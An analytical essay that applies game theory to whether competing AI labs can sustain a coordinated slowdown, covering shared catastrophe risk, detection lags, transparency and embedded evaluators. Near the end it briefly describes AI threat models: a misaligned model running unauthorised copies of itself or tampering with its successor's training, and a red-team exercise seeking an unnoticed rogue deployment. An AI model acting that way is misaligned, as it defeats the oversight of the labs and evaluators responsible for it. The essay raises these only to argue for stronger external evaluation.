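A decisive advantage depends more on whether AI research is accelerating at one lab alone than on whether it is accelerating at all. In October, the two accounts together suggested that research might be speeding up at Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind, which could start a permanent lead. Kavukcuoglu's later statement makes this less likely, and Amodei himself wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. If several labs accelerate together, a lead of a few months represents a larger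 gap in capability, but the lead does not necessarily get longer.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from better algorithms rather than greater computing power. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated.

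This finding can support either side. Rivals can catch up more easily because, once they learn of a better algorithm or discover it, they can adopt it without building a new data center. But a lab can also keep an algorithm secret, and an AI system that finds better algorithms could improve itself without waiting for more chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whose argument partly relies on diminishing returns, mention this possibility as a way around them. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a lab with much less of it would find it hard to stay ahead on ideas alone.

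The evidence makes it unlikely that any lab could have won the competition outright in 2026 by breaking an agreement, but it does not show that q will stay below the limit if research becomes largely automated.

### Why belief is enough

The q in the condition is the estimate held by the lab deciding whether to defect. Suppose a lab's leaders think there is a 20 percent chance that a decisive win is possible, and that if it is, one determined push will achieve it. Their q is then 20 percent. With a prize of 10 points a round and δ = 0.9, that is just enough to make the lab defect, even though its leaders think there is an 80 percent chance that no decisive win is possible.

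A lab that doesn't believe a decisive win is possible may still have to race if it thinks its rival believes in one. It would expect the rival to break the agreement, and the best response to a rival that races is to race too. One lab's belief in a decisive win can therefore end cooperation for both, even if that belief is mistaken.

The belief is common at the national level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and cite a congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. They argue that racing strengthens the belief, because a country that races may convince its opponents that they must race too to avoid being dominated. Public statements about winning could have a similar effect between companies.

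Expectations can undermine restraint before anyone thinks a decisive win is possible. If two labs both expect q to pass the limit on a known date, the agreement unravels backward from that date, just as it does when they know the hazard will become too high. A near tie between today's models would not prevent this.

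## A disaster that ends the game for everyone

Players in Axelrod's tournaments could lose points, but they could not stop the next round from taking place. AI labs might cause a disaster that ends the competition for all of them. Like a permanent win, such a disaster is an absorbing state, but it has the opposite effect on incentives because the player who causes it loses too.

Suppose that in any round in which somebody defects, there is a probability p that the game ends and nobody earns anything afterward. Suppose also that the other player always cooperates and never retaliates. In the ordinary repeated game, the best response to such a player is to exploit it in every round. Here, a defection gains T − R immediately but endangers all the later rewards from mutual cooperation, which are worth δR/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

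p ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ)/(δR).

With the standard payoffs, p has to be at least 7.4 percent when δ = 0.9, and at least 0.7 percent when δ = 0.99. A shared risk above that level turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Restraint is then the better choice even without any threat of retaliation, but only if the other player is restrained too. Against a player who defects in every round, the risk exists anyway, and cooperating earns 0 instead of 1.

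### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a shared risk that depends on how far AI capabilities have outrun safety. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress.
2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.
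3. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike, at a hazard rate that either stays constant or rises with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
4. Until then, a firm's profit grows at the rate α times its own speed, minus β times its rival's speed. Since α is larger than β, profits grow at the rate α − β when both firms race.
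5. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must be larger than α − β. Otherwise, racing forever without a disaster would be worth an infinite amount.

The model compares two patterns of behavior. In the racing pattern, both firms always move at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold move at the threshold's speed, g. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to slow down and let it.

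The results depend on the effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would give permanent racing, starting from the threshold, the same value as it has under the actual hazard. For each unit of current profit, permanent racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) to each firm, and permanent pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth more when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profits that the firms give up by slowing down together.

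A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because it doesn't benefit from a slowdown by the rival. These two amounts are the cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. The last column applies them to α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Result | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
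| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not | Above 1 |

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold. If firms can also react to the history of play, permanent racing is the only outcome when the hazard is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough. This requires r + λ to be more than 5 in the example.

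The three ranges correspond to three familiar games. Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, have to choose between racing and pacing once and for all, and face a constant hazard. With r = 3, the model's profit function gives these payoffs:

| Hazard | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.43 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
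| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.31 | Stag hunt |

In the middle range, pacing still depends on reciprocity. Fudenberg and Koh show that a form of grim trigger can sustain it whenever both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. The firms need no minimum level of patience, because each sees the other's speed and can respond at once, before the other gains anything from a breach. In their version with hidden development, a breach goes unnoticed for a while, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

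### Why one firm's slowdown is not enough

Both firms prefer pacing in the middle range, but neither can bring it about by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9, one firm has a capability of 0.20, which is at the threshold, and its rival has a capability of 0.10.

If the leader paces, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time, with no risk in the meantime. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has lost its lead and has to race again. In that case, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 for each unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. If the rival instead began to pace once it caught up, the slowdown would be worth 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will join in.

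The leader's slowdown doesn't determine what the rival does after catching up. If each firm expects the other to race whatever happens, both are right to race. They would have to change those expectations together, for example by talking to each other.

Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing down even if the rival never does, because the risk it avoids while the rival catches up outweighs the lead it gives up. This is the clearest case in which restraint benefits a firm without reciprocity, but it applies only to a firm that is ahead. When the firms are level, a firm that slows down alone doesn't reduce the risk, because its rival immediately becomes the leader and passes the threshold.

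The larger a leader's lead, the longer it can keep the frontier safe. If g is 1/2, a lead that took four months of full-speed work to build lasts eight months when the leader paces and the rival races. The best released models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November 2026, so if their internal models were equally close, neither company could have lowered the risk for long by acting alone.

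*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that in a winner-takes-all race the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision. Suppose a lab believes that somebody will deploy a dangerous system, and that the chance c of a catastrophe is the same whoever deploys it. Let W and L be the payoffs from winning and losing the race if there is no catastrophe. Deploying first is then worth (1 − c)W minus the expected cost of the catastrophe, and coming second is worth (1 − c)L minus the same cost. The difference is (1 − c)(W − L), so the lab prefers to be first however terrible the catastrophe would be.

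The algebra is correct, but it depends on the assumption that the lab's restraint has no effect on whether the dangerous system appears. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this holds for level firms if the rival will race regardless, but not if the rival would slow down in response. The shared danger can therefore motivate restraint only in labs that believe their choices affect the total risk.

### How much risk profit-seeking firms would accept

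The cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 are rates per unit of time, and the model doesn't fix the unit. If racing would make both firms' profits grow by 50 percent a year, one unit is about two and a half years, and the cutoffs correspond to an 18 percent and a 33 percent chance of disaster each year. With 10 percent growth, they correspond to 4.7 and 9.1 percent. Fast growth makes firms willing to run very large risks because each year of racing increases everything they expect to earn later. The model exaggerates this somewhat, because it assumes that profits keep growing at the same rate forever.

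Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms have less growth to give up. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. If the danger rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also lowers the effective hazard of racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as large as the second. But if the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

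When the hazard rises with distance, it is also easier to keep more patient firms pacing, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

Restraint is much harder to restore once the firms are well past the threshold, because their existing models remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and r = 3, even firms following the pacing pattern race forever if the wait would be longer than 0.12 units. With profits growing by 50 percent a year, that is less than four months. If labs postpone an agreement until the danger is obvious, it may therefore come too late to restrain firms that care only about profits.

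The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need access to more capable models to make progress on safety, a slowdown would lower g and lose some of its value. If labs moved staff and computing power from capabilities to safety during a slowdown, g would rise.

### A race that stops by a definite point

Fudenberg and Koh make different assumptions in *Racing to Ruin*. Each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. Only development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep profiting from their existing technology without further risk. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading technology is and never falls as it advances.

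If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a point beyond which neither will go. It is the first point at which the hazard is at least as large as the proportional gain in profit that a firm would get from advancing a little further while its equally advanced rival stood still. The argument runs backward:

1. Suppose one firm has already stopped. The other gains nothing by going beyond this point, so it stops there too.
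2. Now suppose that both are still active at this point. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop as well.
3. Stopping together is better for each of them than continuing, so the race ends there at the latest.

The firms only need to observe each other clearly, without any agreement or threat of punishment. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms. But the race has a definite end only if the hazard eventually grows as large as the gain from advancing.

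There is also a lower limit, because in every equilibrium the leading firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, meaning a firm whose rival never got started. The two limits are far apart in one of the paper's examples, where the firms compete for shares of a growing prize, a more advanced firm gets a larger share, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. With the paper's other values, the monopolist stops after 1.9 units of time, when the cumulative chance of disaster is 44 percent. The upper limit is 3.5 units, when that chance is 78 percent, and in one equilibrium both firms reach it.

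In another example, the firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their costs. The two limits are 0.51 and 0.59 units, and the chances of disaster are 23 and 25 percent. Competition for market share matters much less in this case, so it adds little to the risk a monopolist would accept anyway. Merging the labs, or letting one of them win, would not by itself make profit-seeking development safe.

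This race is easier to end when stopping is irreversible, because a firm that stops can't catch up later and its rival has less reason to keep going. Real labs that paused would keep their chips, staff and models, and could resume within days. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also lets firms resume after stopping. When pauses are reversible, a lab loses less by pausing first, since it can go back to racing if nobody follows. But a rival's pause is also less reassuring, so the labs have to keep watching each other.

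### When defection makes the game worse

In both papers, firms can calculate how much they would lose in a disaster. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) studied whether players who merely imitate successful strategies also cooperate more when defection lowers the payoffs available in later rounds.

In the simplest version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2 points in a good state or 1.2 points in a bad state. The players are in the good state only if both cooperated in the previous round. Simulated populations of 100 players moved quickly toward full cooperation when the players' actions determined the state, but cooperated little when the state was fixed, whether good or bad.

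The strategy behind this result is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Suppose one of two players using it defects once, in the good state. The defector gains 1 point by not cooperating. In the next round both players defect, so the defector loses the 1 point that mutual cooperation would have given it. In the round after that, both cooperate again but are still in the bad state, where the benefit is 0.8 points lower. The defector therefore gains 1 point and loses 1.8. If the state never changed, it would lose only 1 point, the same amount it gained.

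In another version, which more closely resembles a disaster, each defection had some probability of ending all profitable play. This also increased cooperation, but average payoffs were highest when that probability was small. The simulated players occasionally defected by mistake, and if the probability were high, many of those mistakes would end the game.

Players also cooperated more when defection did its damage faster. In four-player games, the cooperation rate was 90 percent when a single defection immediately reduced the benefits of cooperation to their lowest level. It was 77 percent when the damage was gradual, 68 percent when it was delayed, and 15 percent when there was no damage.

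An AI disaster might give much less warning than this. A lab could cross the safety threshold many times and see only higher profits, and if the worst happened, nobody would be left to learn from it. Hilbe and colleagues' populations learned from the results of many interactions, but labs would have to rely on reasoning about the risk, or on smaller accidents that damage the whole industry through lost customers or stricter regulation.

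Cooperation also depends on whether players know what state they are in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared populations that could see the state with populations that could not. In a game where any defection from the good state led to one round in the bad state, informed players learned to cooperate consistently, while uninformed players mostly defected. Information usually helped in the games examined, with some exceptions. In one exception, players left the bad state only if at least one of them cooperated, and uninformed players cooperated somewhat more.

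Labs are closer to the uninformed players. They can measure capabilities at least roughly but have no agreed way to measure safety progress, so they can't easily tell which side of the threshold they are on.

### Who bears the disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. In a small extension of the model, a firm that regards a disaster as m times as bad as losing all its future profits behaves as though the hazard were m times as high, so both cutoffs are divided by m. With profits growing by 50 percent a year and m = 10, pacing becomes possible at a 2 percent annual chance of disaster instead of 18 percent, and racing stops being an equilibrium at 4 percent instead of 33 percent.

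The value of m can also be less than 1. For example, a lab might stay in business even after terrorists used its model to kill many people. If only one disaster in four would end the lab's profits and the others would cost it nothing, m is 1/4. The minimum annual risk at which pacing is possible then rises from 18 to 56 percent.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks labs already have enough reason to be careful. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he opposed a coordinated slowdown, arguing that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm and that every lab has the incentive and ability to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, similarly said that market forces were enough without new laws.

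Liability raises m for accidents that a court can trace to one lab and that the lab can afford to pay for. A court cannot take more than the company owns, and liability has no effect on a disaster that leaves no courts. Liability also doesn't solve the problem of shared risk. A lab that trains its own models safely can still lose everything in a disaster that a rival causes, so even a careful lab has reason to care how fast the others are moving.

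Some pressures also make immediate profits matter more. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But in September 2026 Anthropic was heading toward a potentially record-breaking public share sale. OpenAI had similar plans but said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

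### Labs that disagree about the risk

The models assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. In September 2026, the industry's leaders did not agree. According to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026), a researcher who had left Anthropic warned that AI could "kill us all" by 2030, while Huang called such worries "made up". The US president and the Chinese authorities also dismissed them as fearmongering. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported some form of slowdown, but they may still have disagreed about the size of the risk.

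Suppose one lab in Fudenberg and Koh's model puts the effective hazard at 1.2 and the other puts it at 0.3, below the lower cutoff of 0.5. The less worried lab expects to earn more from racing than from pacing, whatever its rival does, so it races. If the more worried lab is ahead, it can keep the frontier safe only until its rival catches up. After that, slowing down would reduce its profits without reducing the risk, so it does better to race too, even though it considers the race disastrous. Pacing therefore requires both labs' estimates to be above the lower cutoff.

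*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this problem as the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer may determine what happens even if all the developers try to act responsibly. More developers make it worse. If each lab has an independent 20 percent chance of underestimating the hazard badly enough to prefer racing, the chance that at least one does so is 36 percent with two labs and 67 percent with five. The labs read much of the same research, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes the increase smaller.

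Frontier labs may also be more optimistic than most experts, because people who consider the technology uncontrollable are less likely to build it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that nobody can escape an existential risk by winning the race, but that this does less to restrain developers who discount the risk or believe they can control advanced AI. Fear of losing can also weaken restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

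A lab that underestimates the risk behaves the same way as one that cares too little about the harm. Suppose one lab thinks the hazard is 0.3 and gives a disaster its full weight, while another thinks the hazard is 0.9 but gives a disaster a third of that weight. Both will race. New evidence of danger could persuade the first to pace, but the second would need different incentives, such as greater liability. Rivals that can see only the racing won't know whether to try evidence or incentives.

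Shared testing could narrow real disagreements. Musk proposed giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, arguing that they understand the technology better than officials do and "have an incentive to keep the others honest". But competitors would also have an incentive to exaggerate the dangers of a rival's model to delay its release. Their findings would be more convincing if the lab under review could check the evidence, or if the reviewers had to apply the same standard to their own models.

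## Secrecy and slow detection

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic pacing model, firms notice a breach at once. Real labs can see their rivals' released models, prices and announcements, but not their internal models, which rivals have trained and use themselves but haven't released. A breach may therefore be discovered late, be unclear, or be visible to only some labs, and each of these weakens the threat of retaliation in a different way.

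### What each player can see

Monitoring is what each player learns about the others' moves, and how soon. Game theorists distinguish three kinds:

- Under perfect monitoring, every player sees exactly what the others did before moving again. Two labs that published the details of each training run as it started would come close to this.
- Under imperfect public monitoring, everyone sees the same noisy signal. A benchmark score is an example, because it depends on how fast a lab is developing but also on how well its model happens to suit the test.
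- Under private monitoring, each player gets its own signal and doesn't know what the others got. A lab that hears from a new recruit that a rival has begun a larger training run is in this position.

Some form of the folk theorem holds in all three cases, but each requires more than the last. With perfect monitoring, sufficiently patient players need only a credible punishment. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin extended the theorem to noisy public signals, provided the signals help players judge who deviated as well as whether anyone did. In 2022, Takuo Sugaya published a general version for private signals, which uses strategies far more complicated than tit for tat.

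Identifying who deviated matters because punishing everyone causes large losses for the group. If the signal points to one player, the others can switch to a pattern of play that is worse for that player and better for themselves, so the group as a whole loses little. If the signal shows only that somebody probably cheated, the players can deter cheating only by giving up all cooperation for a time.

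### Price wars without cheating

Cartels have long faced this problem. The members agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each can gain by secretly selling more. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then all compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

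In the model's equilibrium, no firm cheats, so every price war starts with a fall in demand. The firms cut prices even though they know no one has cheated, because if low prices didn't lead to price wars, each firm would start to cheat.

We can calculate the loss in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players see an alarm with probability e after a round in which both cooperate, and with a higher probability d after a round in which one defects. The payoffs are now averages, since a player who received exactly 0 would otherwise know what had happened. After an alarm, both players defect for a while, and each loses K points as a result.

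1. Defecting gains 2 points now and makes an alarm more likely by d − e. To deter it, the discounted punishment δK has to be at least 2/(d − e).
2. False alarms go off with probability e even when nobody defects, so this punishment costs each player 2e/(d − e) points a round on average.
3. The best average payoff is therefore 3 − 2e/(d − e).

The discount factor does not appear in the last expression, so more patience does not reduce the loss. Patience affects only whether a long enough punishment exists, which requires δ to be at least 1/(1 + d − 2e). The table assumes a 10 percent chance of a false alarm.

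| Chance of an alarm after a defection | Best average payoff | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | No δ is high enough |
| 30% | 2.00 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 2.75 | 0.59 |

With these payoffs, the players can cooperate only if a defection more than doubles the chance of an alarm.

Porter (1983) had already looked for this pattern in a real cartel, in *A Study of Cartel Stability*. The cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, was a group of American railways that fixed rates for eastbound freight from Chicago in the 1880s, when such agreements were still legal. Each railway was allotted a share of the traffic, and the committee's office compiled weekly shipment figures. A railway could see its share fall, but the cause could be either a rival's secret discount or chance.

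Using weekly data from 1880 to 1886, Porter found that the railway cartel switched between cooperation and price wars. In cooperative weeks, the price of shipping grain was roughly two-thirds higher and the railways carried about a third less. The wars came mainly in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and the cartel recovered from them. Even in cooperative weeks, the price stayed below what a monopolist would have charged. This fits the theory, since a more moderate price leaves less to gain by cheating. The data don't prove that false alarms set off the wars. New railways entered the market in the same years and may have caused some of the wars.

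The railways had two advantages over AI labs. They could count freight every week, and a price war did no lasting damage because they could raise their rates again. A false alarm between labs would start a race that pushed capabilities further ahead of safety, and the labs could not reverse that by agreeing to cooperate again.

### Signals that only one player sees

Private signals are the hardest case because the players can't agree on when punishment is due. Suppose two labs are keeping to an agreement, and one receives a private signal that the other has broken it.

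1. If the first lab is confident that its rival is keeping to the agreement, it should conclude that the sign is false.
2. The rival doesn't know about the sign. If the first lab retaliates, the rival will see an unprovoked breach and may retaliate in turn.
3. The first lab therefore does better to ignore the sign.
4. If it always ignores such signs, though, the rival can break the agreement safely.

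Theorists have found equilibria that escape this circle, often by making each player indifferent between punishing and forgiving. But Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Observations on Cooperation*, cite a result of Heller's that every equilibrium of this kind then in the literature is unstable, because an arbitrarily small group of players who always defect can upset it.

Their own model concerns strangers in a large population who meet once, after each has privately looked at a sample of the other's past encounters. More information does not always make cooperation more stable. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is unstable if players see only whether their partner defected, or only whether an encounter ended in conflict. It can be unstable even if they see both sides' moves. It is stable if the sample shows only the occasions when the partner was the sole defector.

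Habitual defectors provoke others into defecting against them, so a player who sees both sides' moves treats a mutual defection as stronger evidence of bad character than a lone one, and punishes the lone defection too lightly to deter it. This result assumes a population of strangers, so it doesn't carry over directly to a handful of labs that deal with each other for years. But it suggests that the design of a shared record matters as well as its level of detail.

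The most direct remedy for private signals is to make them public. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed that players can support cooperation much more easily if they can report to each other what they saw. An independent body that publishes its findings does something similar for labs, since each lab sees the same findings and knows that the others can see them too.

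### How long a breach can stay hidden

Even a perfectly accurate signal can arrive too late. In a version of the pacing model with hidden development, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm keeps a new AI model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. The AI model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race for time L before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress, and the rival can't close that lead by racing too.

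Let B(L) be the value of such a breach and P(0) the value of permanent pacing, both per unit of current profit. Pacing can last only if B(L) ≤ P(0), so the longest tolerable lag L* solves B(L*) = P(0).

With the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2) and a constant hazard λ, permanent pacing is again worth 0.4. Racing is worth 1/(1.5 + λ) against a rival that never finds out, and 1/(2 + λ) against one that races from the start. The breach is worth a weighted average of the two:

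B(L) = (1 − x)/(1.5 + λ) + x/(2 + λ), where x = exp(−(1.5 + λ)L).

At a hazard of 0.9, for example, the breach is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and approaches 0.417 if the rival never notices. It passes 0.4 when L is 0.61. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 in general gives

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

The last two columns show the results in calendar time, again assuming that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 50 percent a year.

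| Hazard (λ) | Longest tolerable lag (L*) | Chance of disaster per year | L* in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 22% | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 25% | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 31% | 18 |

Secrecy determines the outcome only between the earlier cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. At 1 and above, a lab would not benefit from a breach even if it stayed hidden forever. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however long detection takes.

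The threat behind this result is credible. A firm that discovers a breach doesn't know how far its rival has advanced since the breach, but at these hazards racing is its best response whatever the rival has done in secret.

The model leaves out two effects of unreleased AI systems. A lab can use them to speed up its own research, which makes a secret breach more rewarding. They can also cause harm, which makes a breach more dangerous to the lab itself. These effects work in opposite directions, so the lags in the table might be too long or too short.

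The model also assumes that all firms have the same detection lag. If the lags differed, each firm's temptation to break the agreement would depend on how long its own breach could stay hidden. A lab that opened itself to inspection would make its own promise more believable but would learn nothing about its rivals, so the agreement would still depend on the most secretive lab.

### Trust, and why faster news can hurt

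Labs also need to find out whether a rival has kept a promise to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In their main example, racing forever is an equilibrium if the delay averages more than 15 units of time. If the delay is shorter, the race ends in every equilibrium, though each firm holds out for a while because it would rather stop second.

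They then add doubt about the rival's character. Each firm thinks that the other may be irrational and never stop. In the example, stopping together is worth 10 for each unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74. The outcome depends on trust, meaning the probability each firm gives to its rival's being rational:

- With low trust, firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
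- With medium trust, rational firms can stop together at an agreed time, but racing forever is an equilibrium too. No firm is willing to stop first and hope that its rival will follow.
- With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise be likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this shrinks quickly as trust rises. If trust is 50 percent and news takes 2 units of time on average, it is at most 4.4 percent.

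The boundaries between the zones move with the speed of the news.

| Average delay | Trust is low below | Trust is high above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1.25 | 11% | 13% |

All these percentages are small because stopping together is so much better than racing in this example. The direction in which they change matters more than their size. When news travels faster, stopping first is safer because a rational rival will follow sooner, so the upper boundary falls. But a lab also loses less by waiting, so the lower boundary rises.

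Suppose the firms have agreed to stop today. A firm could secretly continue until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, the firm loses 5.9 of its 10 points by waiting when news takes 4 units of time on average, but only 3.6 when it takes 1.25. If the rival never stops, waiting keeps the firm from stopping alone. Once the loss from waiting is small enough, both firms wait for confirmation and neither stops.

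Two firms with 8 percent trust can stop together if the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56 units, the news arrives fast enough for a firm to stop first. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make matters worse between labs that deeply distrust each other, while a large one would help.

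### When knowing a rival's position adds to the danger

An older model supports a more general warning about transparency. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

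Surprisingly, information can increase the danger in this model. When two teams know both capabilities, the weaker one could win by cutting its safety to just below the leader's level minus the capability gap. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its own safety until undercutting is no longer worthwhile for the weaker team, which happens when the leader's safety equals the gap divided by e. Two evenly matched teams therefore reduce their safety to zero. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, cutting safety improves each team's chances only a little, so each cuts less.

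The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with e = 0.5. Their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and the number in the first column.

| Highest possible capability | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In both rows, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If a team already knows its own, also learning its rival's increases the danger when capability can vary widely and reduces it when capability can vary only a little.

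In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model a race in which a lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals can be more careful when they learn that they are far apart, but they cut corners when they learn that they are close. The second effect is more worrying for rivals as close as Anthropic and OpenAI.

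These models and the pacing model reach different conclusions because information plays a different role in them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, and can't respond to what the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh therefore call it a static race, in which observability is not an issue. In a repeated game, information about behavior makes retaliation possible.

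Labs might get the benefit without the harm by revealing whether they are keeping their commitments, but not exactly how capable their models are. They can't fully separate the two if a commitment is about capabilities. An inspector who certifies that a lab has stayed below a capability limit also tells its rivals that they can overtake the lab by exceeding that limit.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

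Labs announce when they release a model, but they usually don't disclose when they first had a working version. Outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks can arise while a lab is using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, which a test of the finished model does not cover.

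In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, addressed this gap in a pilot report on internal AI agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and looking for ways to launch a rogue deployment unnoticed.

A lab's own reports only partly substitute for such access. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but a rival that relied on it would have underestimated Anthropic's speed.

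METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

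### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to them as part of a wider plan for pacing, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He called them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that such evaluators could shorten or remove the lag in their model.

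Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, but according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it cannot veto their conclusions.

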